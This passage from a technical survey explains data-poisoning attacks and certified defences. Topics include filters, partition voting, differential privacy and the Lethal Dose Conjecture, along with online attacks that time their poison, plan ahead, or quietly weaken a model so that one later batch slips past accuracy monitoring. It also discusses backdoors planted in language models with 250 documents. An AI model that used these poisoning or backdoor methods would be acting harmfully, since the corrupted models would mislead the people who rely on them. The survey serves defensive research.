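| Task | Error without poison | Poison per 100 clean examples | Error when the filter uses the true averages | Error when the filter uses averages of the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1% | 30 | 4% | 40% |
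| Dogs and fish | 1% | 30 | 4% | 22% |
| Film reviews | 12% | 3 | 23% | not tested |

With the true averages, the certified upper bounds on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. The two classes in each image task lie far apart, so any point close to its own class average does little harm. The film reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to whether the review is favourable, and the class averages lie close together, which leaves the attacker plenty of room inside the feasible set. The later attacks by Koh and colleagues did even more damage.

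A real defender doesn't know the true averages and has to estimate them from the poisoned data. Filters that did this still gave useful certificates on the image tasks with up to 5% poison, but at 30% the attacker could shift the averages and thereby move the feasible set.

These certificates are approximate because they assume that training loss is close to test loss and that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. They also require a convex loss, which excludes deep networks. Calculating them requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using them to compare defences at the design stage rather than to guarantee a deployed model's performance.

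### Voting among models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a certificate that works for neural networks and sets no limits on what the poison looks like. Their defence, DPA, has three steps:

1. Use a fixed hash function to assign every example to one of $k$ parts. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by $k$.
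2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Run every test input through all $k$ models and return the answer with the most votes.

Each example is assigned to a part based only on the example itself. Adding or removing one example therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote. If the assignment depended on an example's position in a list, a single insertion could move thousands of other examples to different parts. Training also has to be deterministic, with sorted data and fixed random seeds, so that models trained on unchanged parts come out exactly the same.

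Suppose 250 models classify a photograph, and 160 vote "stop", 70 vote "speed limit" and 20 vote for other signs. Each insertion or deletion can at most turn one "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 45 changes, both labels could have 115 votes. DPA resolves ties in favour of the class with the lower number. The certified radius is therefore 45 if "stop" has the lower number and 44 if "speed limit" does. In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the radius is

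$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\,(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c])}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class has the lower number and 0 otherwise. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. The radius in this example therefore covers only 22 replacements.

The company can compute this radius without having the clean dataset. If its data differs from the clean data by at most 44 changes, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

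The guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data, an assumption that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes explicit. For example, if those models would read a stop sign with a sticker correctly, poison within the radius can't change that answer.

Levine and Feizi measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote is guaranteed to classify correctly despite a given number of changes. The last column below gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

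| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German road signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

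The radius cannot exceed $k/2$, so a large radius requires many parts. But with more parts, each model trains on fewer images, so its votes are less accurate. MNIST is easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 images. On CIFAR-10, protection against nine changes reduces clean accuracy to 70%, while ordinary networks in the experiments described earlier reached 92% to 95%.

Nine changes are also very few compared with real attacks. The gradient-matching attacks altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, which counts as 1,000 changes. Certifying a prediction against that many would take at least 2,000 parts of 25 images each. The figures are conservative in one respect, because they are calculated as if the attacker could design different poison for every test image. A single poisoned dataset might not change all the uncertified predictions.

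The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version of DPA tolerated 392 flipped labels on CIFAR-10 and had a clean accuracy of 89.0%.

Later methods use the same data more efficiently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) assigns each example to several models in a planned pattern. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes, so a model that first voted for another class still contributes to the result.

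Other researchers certify a single training run instead of a vote. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general method for standard training that never certifies a model an attack could break (soundness) and never fails to certify a robust one (completeness). Exact answers will probably take a lot of computation for large models. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the exact number of changes needed to flip one prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, and computes upper and lower bounds instead.

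### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a trained model from revealing whether any one person's record was in its training data. A learner with this property adds random noise during training so that one record has little effect on the result. More precisely, a randomised learner $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible models,

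$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures privacy, not the error rate in Kearns and Li's theorem. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, point out that the same property limits poisoning. Changing one example can multiply a probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so an attacker who changes $k$ examples can multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

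Suppose a learner trained on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a classifier that misreads a particular stop sign. The table shows how high an attacker could raise this chance.

| Examples changed | Upper limit with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Upper limit with $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 2.7% | no limit |
| 40 | 55% | no limit |
| 47 | no limit | no limit |

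The guarantee weakens exponentially as the budget grows. A smaller $\varepsilon$ extends it to more examples but requires more noise, which usually lowers accuracy.

Neural networks usually get a weaker guarantee. DP-SGD, the standard private training method, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. It satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, which allows each probability to rise by a further small amount $\delta$, and these increases accumulate over the $k$ changes. Ma and colleagues give each attack a score that is zero when the learned model is exactly what the attacker wants. If $\delta = 0$, no number of changes can bring a positive average score down to zero, but if $\delta > 0$, a finite number may be enough.

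They also designed attacks on two kinds of private learner, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds noise to the finished parameters. The attacks worked once the attacker could change enough examples, but they did less damage than the proven limit allows. That limit may be looser than it needs to be, or stronger attacks may exist.

In tests with *Amulet* (2025), a software library for studying how defences interact, the effect of DP-SGD also depended on the budget. It lowered a backdoor's success rate by 95 percentage points with 67 poisoned records but had no effect with 3,367. The paper also cites an analysis that attributes the benefit to the limit on gradients rather than the noise, in settings where the privacy guarantee is too loose to certify anything. Good results from DP-SGD are therefore not evidence that its certificate covers the attack.

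*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines these methods to certify predictions against backdoors. It trains with either DP-SGD or DPA and adds random noise to the test input. The certificate allows up to $R$ changes to the training data together with a change of limited size to the input, so the defender does not have to assume that the trigger alone is harmless. The method combines the two sources of randomness without losing much precision by using a privacy profile, which records the smallest possible $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. The experiments cover MNIST and CIFAR-10. A large visible sticker could still change the input by more than the certificate allows.

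### How much poison any defence could tolerate

DPA's small radius on CIFAR-10 could be a weakness of the method or a limit that no defence can overcome. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a general limit. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can reliably predict the label of a particular input. The conjecture is that, with a training set of $N$ examples, no defence can protect that prediction against more than about

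$$\frac{N}{n}$$

insertions and deletions, up to a constant factor. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and succeeds by making the correct answer no more likely than a random guess.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simple problems. In one of them, the learner can already sort inputs into $k$ groups but doesn't know the groups' names. To learn a group's name, it has to see a labelled example from that group, which takes about $k$ random examples. Each group contains about $N/k$ training examples, so an attacker can swap the names of two groups by relabelling about $2N/k$ examples.

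A more general argument resembles Kearns and Li's proof. Suppose two possible situations call for different predictions, but their data distributions differ by only a small share $\delta$. A learner needs at least about $1/\delta$ examples to tell them apart, while an attacker can make one look like the other by changing about $\delta N$ examples. This is why the number of examples the learner needs and the number the attacker must change should be inversely related. It doesn't prove the conjecture for every task, since a prediction may be hard to learn for reasons that don't help the attacker.

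If the conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible. In the road-sign example, 250 models trained on $n = 200$ images each would use $N = 50{,}000$ images, so $N/n$ is 250, and the radius was 44 or 45. Improving the guarantee then means finding models that need less data. Wang and colleagues did this with stronger data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the new models matched the old ones with half the data, and DPA tolerated about twice as many changes with similar certified accuracy. On the German road signs, it tolerated more than three times as many.

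The conjecture concerns one prediction at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of indiscriminate attacks, because the poison needed to change one prediction may not combine with the poison needed to change another.

### Whether 250 documents contradict the conjecture

Souly and colleagues backdoored language models with 250 documents whether the corpus contained 12 billion or 260 billion tokens. This seems to conflict with the conjectured limit, which would grow in proportion to the corpus if $n$ stayed the same. The following explanation is an interpretation and has not been proven.

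The conjecture limits what the best possible defence could achieve, and ordinary training may fall far short of that limit. Souly and colleagues trained on all the data together. Their trigger was absent from the clean text, so adding clean documents did little to counteract the poison. If the data were instead split among models that vote, a corpus 20 times as large could train 20 times as many models on the same amount of text each, and 250 poisoned documents could still affect at most 250 of them.

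The meaning of $n$ is also unclear for a prompt with a trigger. The conjecture takes the correct answer from the clean distribution, which has no correct answer for a phrase that never occurs in it. If the developer assumes that an unfamiliar phrase should make no difference, a learner that ignores such phrases needs no more examples than for the same prompt without the trigger. In that case $N/n$ may be large, and a suitable defence could tolerate far more than 250 documents. Without that assumption, no amount of clean text determines how the model should respond, and the conjecture gives no useful limit.

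The two results are therefore compatible, but such a defence would be difficult to put into practice. Certifying a prediction against 250 inserted documents with DPA would take at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Dividing the 260-billion-token corpus between them would leave each with about 520 million tokens, less than a twentieth of what Souly and colleagues used for their smallest model. DPA also counts votes for a fixed set of labels, but two language models rarely write exactly the same open-ended answer.

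## How attacks change when the model keeps being updated

In the attacks described so far, the developer trains the model on a dataset that the attacker can no longer change. Recommendation systems, spam filters and malware detectors often keep learning from new data after release. In this online setting, an attacker may be able to see how earlier poison affected the model before adding more.

| | Offline setting | Online setting |
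|---|---|---|
| When does the attacker act? | Once, before training | Repeatedly, between updates |
| What can the attacker observe? | At most the clean data and the training procedure | Possibly also the data so far and the current model |
| Does the order of the examples matter? | Usually little, because training shuffles them | Yes |
| When does the harm count? | Once training has finished | At the end of the stream, or throughout it |

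### Why order matters

Suppose a learner estimates a quantity by averaging 1,000 points. Each point has a weight of 0.001, whatever its position. An online learner might instead start from an estimate $\theta$ and update it with each new point $x$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 0.01\,(x - \theta)$$

A point now has a weight of 0.01 when it arrives, and every later update multiplies that weight by 0.99. The weight falls to 0.001 after about 229 updates and to 0.00007 after 500. Recent poison therefore counts for more than it would in an ordinary average, but old poison fades, so the attacker has to time it well or keep adding more.

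The best time to poison the data depends on when the attacker wants to do harm. Suppose the clean points and the starting estimate are all 0, and the attacker replaces ten of the 1,000 points with 1.

| Position of the ten poisoned points | Ordinary average | Online estimate at the end | Online estimate, averaged over all 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first ten | 0.01 | 0.000005 | 0.01 |
| Every hundredth | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
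| The last ten | 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.0005 |

Poison added at the end does the most damage to the final estimate, almost ten times as much as it would in an ordinary average. An attacker who wants the estimate to be wrong for as long as possible would instead start immediately.

### Choosing where in the stream to attack

Wang and Chaudhuri studied this choice for linear classifiers updated with a single gradient step on each example. Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, and may alter up to $K$ examples. A semi-online attacker tries to spoil only the final classifier $w_T$, while a fully online attacker tries to do as much harm as possible over all the classifiers $w_1, \dots, w_T$.

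The offline gradient relied on training ending at a minimum of the loss, but an online learner generally doesn't end at the minimum for its stream. Wang and Chaudhuri instead differentiate through the updates, as back-gradient optimisation does. In the averaging example, the poisoned point's own update contributes a factor of 0.01 and each later update a factor of 0.99, so the product is the weight calculated above.

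The attacker also has to decide which examples to alter. There are about $10^{55}$ ways to choose 40 examples from a stream of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri tried three shortcuts:

- The incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example has the steepest gradient.
- The interval attack tries different blocks of $K$ consecutive examples and keeps the most damaging one.
- The teach-and-reinforce attack alters a block at the start to teach the wrong classifier, then alters regularly spaced examples to maintain it.

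They tested these attacks on 400-example streams of handwritten digits, pictures of footwear, emails and synthetic points. The attacks were highly effective on everything except the synthetic points. The best of them did more damage than flipping labels, or than putting poison designed for an offline learner at random positions. The interval and incremental attacks mostly chose these positions:

| Learner's step size | To spoil the final classifier | To do harm throughout |
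|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start, or sometimes spread out |
| Falling as $1/\sqrt{t}$ | End | Start, or sometimes spread out |
| Falling as $1/t$ | Start | Start |

The last row differs because a rapidly shrinking step gives early examples more weight. In the averaging example, a step of $0.25/t$ gives the 10th of 1,000 points about 30 times the weight of the last. Learners with this kind of step were the most vulnerable, and the semi-online attacker usually had the easier task. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that a learner is at risk when its classifier depends heavily on a few examples.

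One defence, proposed but not tested, is to average the parameters over the second half of the stream so far. In the averaging example, this would reduce the damage from ten poisoned points at the end of the stream from 0.096 to 0.001. An attacker who knew about the defence would move the poisoned points to the middle of the stream and do about 0.02 of damage, roughly a fifth of the original amount.

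Margiotta and colleagues object that an attacker who knows the entire future stream is effectively solving an offline optimisation problem. Wang and Chaudhuri's semi-online attacker is indeed close to an offline one, except that it also knows the order of the examples, and neither of their attackers has to react to anything unexpected.

### Planning with an unknown future

Being able to react can make an attacker much more effective. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) describes an attack on a system that keeps a random sample of the numbers it receives. The attacker first submits 0.5. If the system keeps that number, the attacker submits only higher numbers from then on. If not, the attacker submits only lower ones. The attacker then submits the midpoint of the remaining range and repeats the procedure.

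Every kept number is smaller than all the later ones, and every discarded number is larger than all the later ones. The sample therefore contains exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, even though the system chose at random. An attacker who couldn't see which numbers the system kept could not arrange this. The attack needs very precise numbers, because the range halves each time. It concerns sampling rather than model training, but developers do sample incoming data for training, so they have a reason to keep their selections secret.

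Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who sees the current model and each new example but doesn't know what will arrive next. They treat the attack as an optimal control problem, like steering a vehicle through unpredictable wind. At each step, the attacker replaces the genuine example $z_t$ with an altered one $a_t$ and pays the cost

$$\lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)$$

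The first term is large when the model $\theta_t$ is far from what the attacker wants, and the second grows with the size of the alteration. The attacker tries to minimise the sum of both terms over time, giving later steps slightly less weight.

The planning attack works as follows:

1. Estimate from past data what future examples will look like.
2. Simulate a stream of future examples and find the best sequence of alterations for it.
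3. Make only the first of these alterations.
4. Observe the next example and plan again.

A second version uses reinforcement learning to train a policy in advance, and the policy then chooses every alteration without further planning. Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with a greedy attacker, who minimises only the attacker's immediate loss, and an idealised one who knows the whole stream. The victim was a clustering algorithm that should have moved its two cluster centres from −2 and +2 to the true values of −1 and +1. The attacker wanted to push them out to −3 and +3. A lower total loss is better for the attacker.

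| Attacker | Total cost over 500 steps |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Planning | 1,265 |
| Trained policy | 1,267 |
| Knows the whole stream | 1,256 |

The planning attacker did less than 1% worse than it would have if it had known the future. It made large alterations early on, which drove the centres quickly towards the target, and then needed only small ones to hold them there. The greedy attacker never made those large early alterations, because with a learning rate of 0.01 a large alteration is penalised immediately but moves the model only slightly, and most of its benefit comes over the following steps.

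The results were similar on ten real datasets, divided between clustering and logistic regression. Planning 80 steps ahead matched the idealised attacker on seven datasets. On the other three, limited computing time allowed planning only 20 steps ahead, and the attack did worse.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the cost of ignorance. If the attacker's estimate of the data distribution is wrong by $\varepsilon$, the total cost exceeds the optimum by at most

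$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of one step and $\gamma$ is the factor by which costs shrink per step. With the experiments' value of $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $9{,}900\,\varepsilon\, C_{\max}$. No attack can cost more than $100\,C_{\max}$ in total, so the limit is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. The experiments are stronger evidence that an attacker can do well without knowing the future.

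### A sudden collapse

Margiotta and colleagues found that greedy attacks can be nearly as good as attacks with full knowledge of the future. This seems to contradict the results above, but the two greedy attackers differ. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker multiplies the harm expected at the next step by roughly the number of steps the learner takes to forget a change, which is about 50 in their linear experiments. Zhang and colleagues' attacker made no such adjustment, so it undervalued changes that last.

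The attacker in this study alters only labels and wants to reverse every prediction. Let $w$ be the correct parameters of a linear classifier, and let $C$ measure how costly it is to alter labels. If data arrives in very large batches, the classifier under the best attack settles at

$$(1 - 2d)\,w \qquad\text{where}\qquad d = \frac{1}{1+C}$$

With $C = 1.1$ the parameters shrink to about $0.05w$, but they still have the right sign, so every prediction is correct. With $C = 0.9$ they become about $-0.05w$, and every prediction is wrong. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 0% as soon as $C$ drops below 1. A developer who tracked only accuracy would get no warning, but could get one by also tracking the size of the classifier's scores, which have already shrunk by about 95% at $C = 1.1$.

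Smaller batches help a greedy attacker who makes the same change to a whole batch, because each change can fit the examples in its batch more closely. At $C = 1.5$, the average parameters are $0.11w$ with ten examples per batch but $-0.33w$ with one. If the attacker controls only a tenth of each large batch, the penalty for altering labels is in effect ten times as large, and the collapse requires $C$ to be below 0.1. Margiotta and colleagues observed similar collapses in several image networks, although they trained only the last layer of the two largest.

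### Poison that makes a later update harmful

Many developers monitor the accuracy of a model that learns online and stop updating the model if its accuracy falls. An attacker who damages the model a little at each step may trigger this safeguard early. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed to avoid this. The early poison leaves accuracy almost unchanged but makes the model fragile, so that one later batch causes most of the damage.

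The attack reverses the idea behind gradient matching. Normally, the gradient of a training batch points in a similar direction to the gradient of the loss on ordinary inputs, so a training step reduces that loss. During the accumulative phase, the attacker alters each batch so that training moves the parameters until the two gradients point in opposite directions. Training on the final batch then raises the loss, even if that batch is clean. Pang and colleagues call this batch the "trigger batch", but unlike a backdoor's trigger, it takes effect during training.

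They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that had already trained for 40 epochs on clean data. The attacker could alter every image in the later batches, but not the labels. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, caused by the final batch.

| Largest pixel change (scale of 0 to 255) | Poisoned final batch alone | Poisoned final batch after the accumulative phase |
|---|---|---|
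| 8 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| About 25 | 2.9 | 11.0 |

In another test, altering a tenth of each batch caused a 6.2-point fall, about half the 12.0-point fall caused by altering whole batches.

The paper's headline result is a much larger drop in accuracy, from 82.1% to 27.7% in a single update. The accumulative phase lasted 1,000 steps, and the final batch was clean. However, the attacker altered the gradients directly, as a dishonest participant in federated learning could, so the result doesn't apply to someone who contributes only images. Capping the length of each gradient at 10 barely helped. With a cap of 1, accuracy fell only to 69.5%, and a cap of 0.1 almost prevented the drop, but tighter caps also slow down honest learning.

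The attacker needs to see the model throughout the accumulative phase and know in advance which batch will come last. If the developer notices the collapse and restores the model from one step earlier, its accuracy recovers but it remains fragile. To remove the cause, the developer must restore a version from before the accumulative phase.

### Filtering a stream

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examines filters that accept or reject each example as it arrives. The learner is a logistic regression model trained online, and the semi-online attacker wants its parameters to end at a chosen target $\theta^*$.

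The simplest filter rejects examples whose feature vectors are too long. It cannot stop this attacker, who can submit examples that point from the current parameters towards $\theta^*$. Each one closes part of the remaining gap. If each closes 10%, 44 examples reduce the gap to less than 1% of its original size. A stricter length limit slows the attack but also excludes more clean data.

Some other filters make the target $\theta^*$ unreachable. Each update adds a positive multiple of $yx$ to the parameters, where $x$ is the example and $y$ is its label, $+1$ or $-1$. If all the permitted values of $yx$ lie in a convex region, their weighted average does too, so the parameters can move only in the direction of some point in that region. If $\theta^*$ lies in any other direction from the starting parameters, the attacker cannot reach it with any amount of poison.

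The slab filter measures each example's distance from its class average along the line between the two class averages. In Wang and colleagues' tests on medical records, digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews, it could resist the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. Koh and colleagues' offline attacks had got past the same kind of filter, but they only needed to raise the error, not reach the exact opposite of the clean classifier. Wang and colleagues also calculated the averages from clean data that the attacker couldn't touch, which a real developer may not have.

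In a second set of tests, the attacker knew only the stream so far, could add poison only at preset times and wanted to cause errors throughout. The outcome then depended on how quickly the learner could undo the damage. Wang and colleagues construct two extreme cases in which the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones:

- If each input is $+1$ or $-1$ and the label is its sign, one clean example contains everything there is to learn. The attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples.
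- If there are 10,000 features and each clean example involves only one of them, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. A clean example corrects one weight, but a poisoned one can push all 10,000 the wrong way.

The real datasets fell between these extremes. Errors were lowest on the medical records, which have nine features, and highest on the film reviews, where the attacks could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. The filters usually worked best when they kept 70% or 90% of the clean data, because stricter filters slowed learning too much and looser ones let in too much poisoned data.

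### Learning one task after another

In continual learning, a model learns a sequence of tasks and has to retain the earlier ones, often after the developer has had to discard their data. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) considers the case where part of every task's data may be poisoned and the learner has access only to the current task. A developer who later suspects an earlier task can't go back and inspect its data.

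An attacker may also concentrate on a single task. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) notes that most standard filters assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. Someone who supplies the data for one task out of 20 could poison most of that task's data and still poison less than 5% of the total. A filter that examines that task alone would then treat the poison as normal and the clean examples as outliers. The paper also notes that the few defences proposed for continual learning mostly deal with backdoors.

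In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study learners that penalise moving away from what they learned earlier. They prove that no defence succeeds if the attacker poisons a fixed proportion of the tasks and can alter each one without limit. Defence may be possible if the attacks are rare or if each is limited in size. For rare attacks, they propose checking tasks against one another to detect the poisoned ones. For limited attacks, they make the model less sensitive to the features that the poison affects.

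Some recent work does not assume an attacker who plans ahead. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned streams of data from connected devices with flipped labels and injected noise, and defended five kinds of online learner with adversarial training. At the highest poisoning rate, the highest F1 scores among the defended learners were 0.904 against flipped labels and 0.933 against noise (F1 is a combined measure of missed detections and false alarms, with a maximum of 1). These results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who watches the learner and adapts.

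### Cases between offline and online

Pretraining a language model in one pass is sequential, and later clean training can weaken a backdoor. But an outsider whose documents are already in the corpus can't react to the half-trained model, so the attack is offline. This resembles Wang and Chaudhuri's semi-online case, except that the outsider doesn't know where in the stream the documents will appear and so can't place them where they would have the most effect.

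**Periodic retraining.** A company that retrains its spam filter every week faces a series of offline attacks. Between attacks, the attacker can send test emails to see which get through, then adjust the next batch of poison. Repetition helps even an attacker who learns nothing. If each weekly attack independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds in 20 weeks is about 64%.

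How long old poison lasts depends on what the company retrains on. Suppose 10,000 emails arrive each week and 100 of the first week's emails are poisoned.

- If the company always trains on everything it has collected, the poison stays in the data. Its share falls from 1% to about 0.02% after a year, but backdoors can work at such rates.
- If the company uses only the last four weeks of email, the poison disappears completely in the fifth week.
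- If it fine-tunes the existing model on each new week of email, the poison leaves the data after one week, but its effect on the parameters may fade only gradually.

In federated learning, participants keep their data and send the server updates to a shared model. A participant can poison their own data and compute the update honestly, or send an update that wasn't computed from any data. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) tests both kinds of attack on search systems that learn from clicks, in a network without a central server. Poisoning the data with false clicks requires no knowledge of the victim, and the paper treats it as a realistic lower bound on what an attacker can do. One of the attacks on updates stays within the normal spread of honest updates, so an outlier filter doesn't detect it.

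Sending updates directly gives the attacker much more freedom than supplying poisoned data. If nine honest participants each send an update of $+1$ and the attacker wants the total to be $-5$, the attacker can send $-14$. Lu and colleagues' thresholds for gradient cancelling exist because a data point can produce only certain gradients, so they don't apply to a participant who makes up the update. The server can limit the size of each update, but it can't find a mislabelled picture by inspecting one.

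### What the developer can still do

A developer who trains offline can examine the whole dataset at once, which methods such as spectral signatures require. The developer can also remove suspicious examples and retrain from scratch, which takes a lot of compute but means the removed examples have no effect on the new model.

A developer who keeps updating a model has to judge each new example when it arrives, by comparing it with earlier data. Genuine examples may also look unusual if the world changes. For instance, a new kind of legitimate email can shift the data in the same way as a poisoning attack, so monitoring for such shifts produces false alarms. Holding new data back for a few days allows more thorough checks, but leaves the model out of date for that time.

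Online training does let developers spot an attack in progress and stop it. They can test every new version on trusted examples, track scores as well as accuracy, and return to an earlier version when something goes wrong. Returning to a clean version requires one saved before the poisoning began, which may be more than 1,000 updates earlier. If developers have also stored the data received since then, they can remove the suspicious part and repeat the remaining updates. Otherwise, they must either lose everything the model learned after the saved version or keep a model that may still be poisoned.
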